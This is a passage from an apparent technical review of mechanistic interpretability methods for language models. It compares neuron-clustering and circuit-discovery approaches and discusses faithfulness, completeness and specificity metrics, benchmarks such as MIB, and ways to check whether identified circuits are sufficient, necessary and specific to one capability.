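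A simpler explanation is that similar inputs activate similar neurons in any network. Medical abstracts and full medical papers use many of the same words, so they would activate some of the same neurons even if the weights were random. Only the change from the untrained to the trained model is evidence of learned organisation, and the study used one random version of each model.

Removing the selected neurons caused some of the expected damage. Pruning the neurons selected for medical abstracts reduced Mistral's score on the professional medicine questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to 62% of its original value. But pruning for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while pruning for the proceedings reduced it only to 78%. This may be because some of the philosophy papers, like many of the proceedings, are in languages other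 than English.

Pruning for code raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of its original value. That test has 100 four-option questions, and the percentages are consistent with a rise from 28 correct answers to 33, so the increase is probably noise. The researchers didn't remove whole clusters, so it's unknown whether a cluster would have been more or less selective than the ranked neurons.

### Specialised neurons gather in some experts

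Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, intervened on clusters in two models. They divided each block of T5 into 16 MoEfication clusters. The other model was Switch Transformer, which Google trained as a mixture of experts, in a version with 16 experts per block. They scored each neuron by how well its highest activation on a text predicted a yes-or-no label. Of their 576 sets of labels, 529 distinguished two senses of a word, 39 marked statements of fact as true or false, and 8 came from tasks such as judging sentiment.

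For each set of labels, they took the 1% of neurons in each layer that predicted the labels best. They counted an expert as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table shows the share of experts that were functional.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfication clusters | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
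| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of T5's random groups qualified for word senses because the significance test treats the sets of labels as independent, even though the same neurons predict many of them. The gap between real and random groups is more informative than the test, and is modest for word senses but large for tasks.

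To test causation, Zhang and colleagues divided each block of T5 more finely, into 96 clusters. In the last four layers, they added random noise to the clusters that best predicted the labels of four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in these layers, about 3% of those in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. They also disturbed equal numbers of top-ranked individual neurons. When the share disturbed exceeded about 6%, disturbing individual neurons did less harm than disturbing whole clusters, even on five tasks not used in the selection.

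Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that neurons in a cluster cooperate. Redundancy could produce the same result, because selecting neurons by their individual rank can leave backups intact. Either way, the clusters captured something that the ranking missed. But the disturbed clusters may have been important for processing any text. The experiments don't rule this out, because they compared the clusters with random neurons, not random clusters, and all nine tasks were classification tasks.

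The result for Switch Transformer was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues limited the last four layers to functional experts, or to an equal number of other experts, and then trained the model further on seven tasks. The average score was 74.5 with the functional experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. Removing the functional experts therefore lowered the average by less than half a point, although other experts may have taken over their functions during the further training.

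They also followed both kinds of model through training. The ranking of experts by how well they predicted a label was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons became stable after about 75%. Averaging over many neurons should give steadier results than using a single neuron, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, because random groups of neurons also settled later than the experts did.

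*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) clustered neurons by their input weights and recorded which clusters were active on eight language tasks. One cluster was active on all eight. The tasks included two datasets about paraphrases and two about whether one sentence follows from another. Another cluster was very active on one dataset in each pair but much less active on the other, so its activity depended more on the dataset than on the ability being tested. The two datasets that activated it most are far larger than the other two, so the difference may have come from fine-tuning.

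### Clustering tasks by the neurons they share

In August 2026, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda combined the routes differently in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They ranked neurons for each of 46 tasks by attribution patching, then clustered the tasks by how many top neurons they shared. The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consisted of minimal pairs. In one social task, replacing "won" with "lost" in "Ali just won the competition" changes how Ali feels.

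They used six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are of equal size, two tasks shared about 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Random sets would share 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

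A clustering algorithm set to produce four groups came close to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Bhandari and colleagues, who worked with whole weight matrices, found almost no such agreement. Han and colleagues found that all four domains relied on largely separate neurons in the same middle and later layers, a division that an analysis of whole matrices would miss.

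Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce the same groups. To check this, the researchers clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead:

| Basis for clustering | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning, from a separate language model | 0.39 |
| Average of standard word vectors | 0.36 |
| Vocabulary | 0.12 |
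| Qwen2.5-32B's own token vectors | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues found that belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for each kind of similarity, though the effect was smallest after adjusting for sentence meaning. They adjusted for similarity between the prompts but not between the answers. They scored neurons at the last token, just before the answer, and the answers to all nine arithmetic tasks are numbers. Neurons that make numbers in general more likely as output could therefore account for some of the overlap among those tasks.

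The same analysis of GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, showed a weaker division between domains. This division almost disappeared without the language tasks, which suggests that the groups depend on the model's ability to solve the problems. However, 0.1% of GPT-2 Small's neurons is only about 37, so its overlaps are much noisier than those of the large models.

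Finally, they ablated each task's top neurons and tested the model on other tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The drops are also large partly because each replacement activation came from the other prompt in the pair, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When the researchers used average activations in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 to 1.8. The drops in other domains were only 0.6 points, so the pattern remained.

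The separation is clearest among the top 0.1% of neurons. Among the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. A researcher who selected the top 5% of neurons for arithmetic would include many that also rank highly for unrelated tasks.

### The modes of a single neuron

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire examined how many functions a neuron has in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. On different inputs, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into modes, each representing one way the model uses the neuron.

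Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron that mostly handles Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations matter most. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than saying that a neuron has only one function, because a neuron can contribute different concepts on different occasions.

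If most neurons have one main mode, assigning each to a single cluster loses less than if they had many. But a mode is much narrower than a capability. A neuron that only promotes numbers ending in 4 could contribute to addition, dates and program output, and it would rank highly for all three.

The number of modes also depends on the text sampled. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A mode that appears only in such situations would be missing from a sample of ordinary text.

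### Training a model to have separable groups

All these researchers looked for groups in models not trained to have separable abilities. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead trained a mixture of experts so that groups of experts could work on their own. Their model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. One expert is always active, and a learned router picks eight of the other 127 for each token.

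In an ordinary mixture of experts, each token's choice is independent. EMO adds a restriction during training:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document.
2. Keep the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Make every token in the document choose its eight experts from that pool.

The value of $d$ varies at random between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. The method assumes that the text within a document is usually about one subject, so it needs no labels for subjects such as mathematics or law.

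Wang and colleagues then used a capability-first method on the finished model. For each subject, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked and deleted the rest. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. In an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, the same cuts lowered accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. Both full models scored about 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points left the ordinary model close to guessing.

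They also grouped tokens by which experts the router favoured. In EMO, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, while in the ordinary model they corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions or proper names. This may help explain why so many of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found in a normally trained model complete common phrases.

Small subsets of the ordinary model still performed poorly when their experts were selected in a more elaborate way, and Wang and colleagues conclude that separability has to come from training. Their conclusion is convincing for whole experts but may not apply to neurons. An expert that specialises in prepositions could still contain a few neurons that matter mainly for physics, and Han and colleagues found fairly separate sets of neurons in models with ordinary training. The conclusion is also consistent with the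 results for Switch Transformer, whose experts could be more specialised than random groups without being able to work alone.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were enough to handle a subject. They also suggested switching experts off to remove a subject, but did not test this. The training restriction slightly lowered some scores. The full EMO model scored 12.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9% for the ordinary model.

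### Where the two routes agree and what each misses

Direct comparisons are still rare. Only two of these studies, one by Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman and one by Zhang and colleagues, selected neurons for particular kinds of text or task and compared them with clusters built from the same model's weights. Both date from 2024 or earlier and selected neurons by their activations, without patching or gradients. Only Zhang and colleagues disturbed the clusters as well as the individually selected neurons.

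On this limited evidence, the two methods' results partly match for broad kinds of text and simple classification tasks, but match less in the middle layers of Mistral. Whether they match for narrower abilities is mostly untested, apart from the addition neurons that both methods found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The noise experiment on T5 suggests that ranking neurons individually can miss some that matter as a group. Clustering can miss a small set of important neurons if it splits them across several groups or puts them in a large one. The 0.1% of neurons that best separated Han and colleagues' domains would be a small fraction of any cluster that covered a tenth of the model.

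Existing tools allow a better comparison. A researcher could use attribution patching to rank the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effect on addition, then check how many of Shilov and colleagues' eight addition neurons appear near the top. Ablating those eight and the eight highest-ranked neurons separately would show which set addition depends on more.

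## Testing whether the selected set is sufficient and necessary

Most rankings score components one at a time, and most clustering algorithms don't measure performance, so researchers still have to test the selected set as a whole. They either ablate everything outside the set, to see whether the set is sufficient for the capability, or ablate only the set, to see whether it is necessary.

### Scoring the two tests

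The usual score for sufficiency is faithfulness. If $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is the performance of the circuit alone and $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with every component ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model has 0.5, and the circuit alone has 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the fully ablated model scored 3.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.3, because the model would reach most of the circuit's 3.3 with every component ablated.

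Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the first example, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.7 has a faithfulness of 1.2, which can happen when the ablated components were lowering the logit difference. A circuit with a logit difference of −0.2 has a faithfulness of −0.2, which means it does worse than a circuit with no components.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, used the unnormalized difference between the circuit's score and the model's. The model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed by 0.46, or 13%. This gap is harder to interpret without the score of the fully ablated model.

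Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that an average can also hide failures on individual prompts. For example, faithfulness scores of 0.4 and 1.2 on two prompts average 0.8, although the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on neither. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates faithfulness for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, the denominator of that pair's score is near zero, and the score can dominate the average. Faithfulness also rises if the retained components can use connections that aren't in the circuit.

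For the opposite test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a score they call kill, which divides the damage from removing the circuit by the damage from removing everything:

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.9, the kill score is 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6. If ablating a random set of the same size gives a kill score of 0.1, the damage beyond chance is 0.5. A circuit with a complete backup elsewhere in the model can have a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0. A block that every prompt depends on can have a faithfulness of 0 and a kill score of 1.

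### Completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* adds two criteria because of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is complete if it contains all the components the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary ones.

Testing completeness means removing the same components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$. If the circuit is complete, its performance $m(C \setminus K)$ should stay close to the model's, $m(M \setminus K)$, for any subset $K$ of the circuit. Suppose heads A and B can each do a task alone, and the circuit contains only A. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing A lowers its performance from 1 to 0, while the model's stays at 1 because B still works. The circuit is therefore incomplete.

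Tests of minimality need a similar precaution, because a head with a backup in the same circuit looks unnecessary when researchers remove it alone. A component therefore belongs in a minimal circuit if removing it affects performance once some set $K$ of other components is gone.

Most circuits have too many subsets to test them all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual shortcut of ablating randomly chosen parts of the circuit. Random selection could easily miss the one combination that exposes a backup.

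Adding components tends to make a circuit more complete but less minimal. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies all three criteria to attention heads that let a model learn labels from examples in the prompt. For one kind of label, a circuit of 79 heads had a faithfulness of about 0.59 by the formula above, compared with 0.06 for a random set of about the same size. A larger circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The paper acknowledges that the circuit it describes is not sparse.

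### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 doesn't show whether a circuit is unusually good for its size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit may be ahead on 40% to 60% of prompts.
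2. Independence: once the circuit is ablated, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
3. Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its performance more than removing an edge that doesn't matter. To get edges of this kind, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic, made by compiling programs into a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. Among these four, the induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. The Greater-Than circuit completes the year in sentences about how long a war lasted, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

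| Test | Synthetic (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The circuits for indirect objects and Greater-Than, the only two from a real language model (GPT-2 Small), failed every strict test. However, the equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the full model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that is 1% worse on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

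The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits of each size from paths between the model's input and output. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits outperformed those containing 30%.

Ablating each of the four hand-made circuits also did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges from outside that circuit. When the random sets could include edges from the circuit itself, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test.

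Surprisingly, on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, ablating the whole model changed performance less than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from a contrast prompt, but not when they were zero. The reason may be that patching the whole model produces its normal answer to the contrast prompt, while patching only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The change in performance from ablating a circuit is therefore not enough to judge the circuit by.

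Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, without making either less faithful, so neither circuit was minimal. This is another reason not to judge automatic methods only by whether they recover these circuits.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare circuit-finding methods, not individual circuits. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and MIB uses each model only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

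To avoid choosing one circuit size, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against the share of edges $k$ gives a curve, and two areas summarise it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model's performance, so the best score is 0. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1 at every size, it would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If they had 1.5 at nearly every size, it would have a CPR of about 1.5, which is better, and a CMD of about 0.5, which is worse.

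The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column comes from a separate model trained to use a known circuit to identify indirect objects. It gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
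|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Scores for heads and blocks, with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

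Across the models and tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both measures. On the known circuit, though, it was slightly worse than plain EAP, so the method that finds the most faithful circuits isn't necessarily the best at finding the right edges. Scoring whole heads and blocks worked poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large.

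Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small, given that the gradient methods only estimate what it measures. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow. They also point out that it scores edges one at a time, but the learned mask, which scores edges together, wasn't the best method either.

Because the areas weight all circuit sizes equally, circuits with more than half of the model's edges determine half of each score, while those with less than 1% of the edges determine about 1%. For example, a random baseline whose circuits have zero faithfulness at every size up to half the model, and 1 for the full model, gets a CMD of 0.75. A good score therefore provides little information about the small circuits that researchers most want to find.

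### What the shared task added

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited outside teams to compete on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports three teams and eight methods for finding circuits. Two teams kept existing ways of scoring edges but changed how they combined the scores or used them to select edges.

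Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that the sign of an edge's EAP-IG score can depend on the sample of prompts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges changed sign for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, and 6.5% did for multiple choice in Qwen. They tried three remedies:

- Bootstrapping draws ten new samples from the discovery prompts, with repeats allowed, and scores every edge on each. It keeps an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score is clearly above or below zero.
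- Ratio-based selection reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute score. This prevents edges that work against the right answer from taking up too much of the circuit.
- Integer linear programming replaces the greedy construction. It finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges, so it can accept a weak edge now to reach a strong one later.

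Bootstrapping raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but it made CMD much worse for Qwen, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 on the indirect object task. Nikankin and colleagues also divide the spread between bootstrap samples by the square root of ten, although that spread already measures the uncertainty in the average. Their 95% intervals are therefore about three times too narrow, which makes the filter less strict than it appears.

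Ratio-based selection alone improved CMD in three of the six cases, and nearly halved it for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, from 0.041 to 0.022. On the public test data, the chosen combinations beat the greedy baseline in four of the six cases for each measure, mostly by small amounts. Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. This suggests that inaccurate edge scores were a bigger problem than the greedy search.

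*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined several methods into ensembles. One ensemble averaged each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Another trained a mask, starting from EAP-IG scores. A hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. On three combinations of model and task from the private test set, the hybrid had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG alone, and both had an average CMD of 0.03. The hybrid's circuits therefore performed the task more strongly without matching the model more closely.

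Very high CPR values are hard to interpret as faithfulness. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 on the private test set, so on average its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits may help someone looking for components that promote an answer, but they don't describe how the model normally behaves.

### When the worse circuit has the higher score

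All these comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They started from 14 reference circuits. Four were published circuits from trained models: those for indirect objects, Greater-Than and docstrings, and an eight-head circuit that predicts acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain known circuits.

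They made altered versions of each reference circuit by removing some components and adding the same number from outside. The changes ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random seeds for each amount. They then scored every circuit in two ways:

1. Faithfulness $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. They calculated it with three kinds of replacement: activations from other prompts, means and zeros.
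2. Held-out behaviour $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 new prompts that match the full model's, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, it is the share of years that are late enough. The replacement activations always come from other prompts.

A pair is misranked if circuit $B$ behaves better than circuit $W$ but has lower faithfulness:

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues also ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, with a different seed each time, and compared the circuits each method returned. Edge-SP is a learned-mask method. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for the trained models.

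| Circuits compared | Other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Altered, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Altered, docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Altered, acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

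With zero ablation, choosing between two altered Greater-Than circuits by faithfulness was no better than chance. In these cases, the circuit with the higher score was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Using the logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates for the discovered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts.

The rates in the first column are less worrying. When altered circuits from the trained models were misranked, the median loss in held-out behaviour was one percentage point, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points. Discovered circuits were misranked more often, but the average loss was only one or two points. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and with 100 prompts a small difference can easily be noise.

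The other two columns partly reflect how Geng and colleagues defined the better circuit. Held-out behaviour is a kind of faithfulness measured with activations from other prompts, so faithfulness measured the same way has an advantage. If they had measured held-out behaviour with zeros instead, zero ablation would probably have looked better.

The models with known circuits provide stronger evidence against zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit matched 99.9% of the model's answers. Yet zero ablation scored an altered version higher than the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, even though the altered versions matched 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers on average.

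Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough to reverse the ranking.

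This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and a restored signal can supply information the circuit would not have computed itself. They present the experiment as a diagnosis and don't offer a replacement for faithfulness.

### Several checks instead of one score

Some researchers respond to these problems by reporting several checks. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to search for circuits, with faithfulness as part of its reward, so the agent could find circuits that exploit the score. The paper therefore also checks whether each circuit contains components that people had already identified, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does as well.

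Seth and colleagues built six checks into CircuitKIT, which they released in July 2026. The first two use the faithfulness formula. One replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from contrast prompts, and the other replaces them with means or zeros. The third compares the circuit with random sets and with sets chosen by the size of their weights. The fourth repeats the patching test on altered prompts, such as paraphrases. The fifth tests whether discovery gives the same circuit on new samples, and the sixth tests whether the circuit works on a related task.

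The table compares six discovery methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Its last column gives the share of 15 known heads that appeared among each method's top 15 components.

| Method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
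| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

EAP-GP, a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path along which it averages gradients, had perfect faithfulness with patching but only 0.22 with zero ablation. CD-T, which traces relevant signals through the model without gradients, did well on both tests, but its top 15 components included 12 MLP blocks and none of the known heads. This doesn't prove CD-T wrong, because its tested circuit contained more than these 15 components and may have included some of the known heads. ACDC did badly partly because the comparison fixed the size of its circuit.

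The same disagreement appeared across models: EAP-IG circuits for two tasks in six models all had a faithfulness of at least 0.91 with patching, but scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 with zero ablation. The lowest score was for the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where the circuit had a perfect score with patching but did only 1.2 times as well as a random one. These circuits are also large, so a high score is less impressive than it would be for a small circuit. The one for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 heads and blocks.

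The two tests can give opposite results. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Its faithfulness was 0.85 with patching, but −2.61 with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The second score means that the circuit alone leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones. Software that reported negative scores as zero would have hidden this.

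High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a ranking is useful for changing the model. Seth and colleagues used ten different rankings to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. IBCircuit's ranking preserved 98.6% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG's preserved only 57.1%, close to the 51.9% for random removal. This result is for one model and one task, and the correlation changed sign on others. When they stored the less important components of two models at lower numerical precision, faithfulness under ablation predicted how much accuracy survived (correlation 0.73), but patching faithfulness did not (0.23).

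## Testing whether the selected set is specific to the capability

A set of components can pass a necessity test for addition because the model needs it for every prompt, and comparing it with random components doesn't rule this out. Suppose an early MLP block turns tokens into vectors that later layers can use. The target and contrast prompts contain different numbers, so patching the block changes the answer, and the block ranks near the top for addition. Ablating it ruins addition, while ablating a random component does little.

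Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that earlier searches for a language network may have selected neurons with unusually large activations. These activations can be up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer, and even storing them less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units include such neurons, zeroing them would damage much more than language. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's $t$, which doesn't change when all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20, so large activations alone wouldn't put a unit at the top.

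### Controls for general damage

A random set should contain the same number of each type of component as the selected set, because an MLP block usually matters more than an attention head. Detecting general-purpose components also requires a second task. Comparing different sets on the same task and comparing different tasks under the same set can lead to different conclusions. The table shows hypothetical drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

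| Ablated set | Addition | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition set | 60 | 50 |
| Translation set | 10 | 15 |

Comparing two sets on one task can make a generally destructive set look specific. Removing the addition set lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, which is 50 more than removing the translation set does, but it also lowers translation accuracy by 50 points, so the addition set is mostly more destructive overall. Comparing tasks under one set has the opposite weakness, because a fragile task loses accuracy whatever the researcher removes, and its own set then looks specific.

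Averaging over both tasks removes both problems if the effects are additive. Comparing sets on each task gives differences of 50 and −35 points, and comparing tasks under each set gives 10 and 5. Both pairs average 7.5 points, which is much weaker evidence of specificity than the 50-point difference alone.

### Blocks that recur and neurons that are specific

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity on six tasks in five models. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which contain school science questions. The models are Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to select components and another 200 to measure accuracy.

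If $C_i$ is the top $K$% of components on prompt $i$, and the consensus circuit $S_P$ keeps those that appear in at least a share $P$ of these sets, consistency is the share of each prompt's set that the consensus circuit covers, averaged over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three prompts have the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. At $P$ = 50%, the consensus circuit contains only a, so reuse is 50%.

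For necessity, they set the consensus circuit to zero and compare the result with zeroing a random set $R$ from the rest of the model, matched in size and component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus S_P)}{\text{acc}(M)}.$$

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

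$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

The table gives the results for $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other rows are averages. The gaps are in percentage points.

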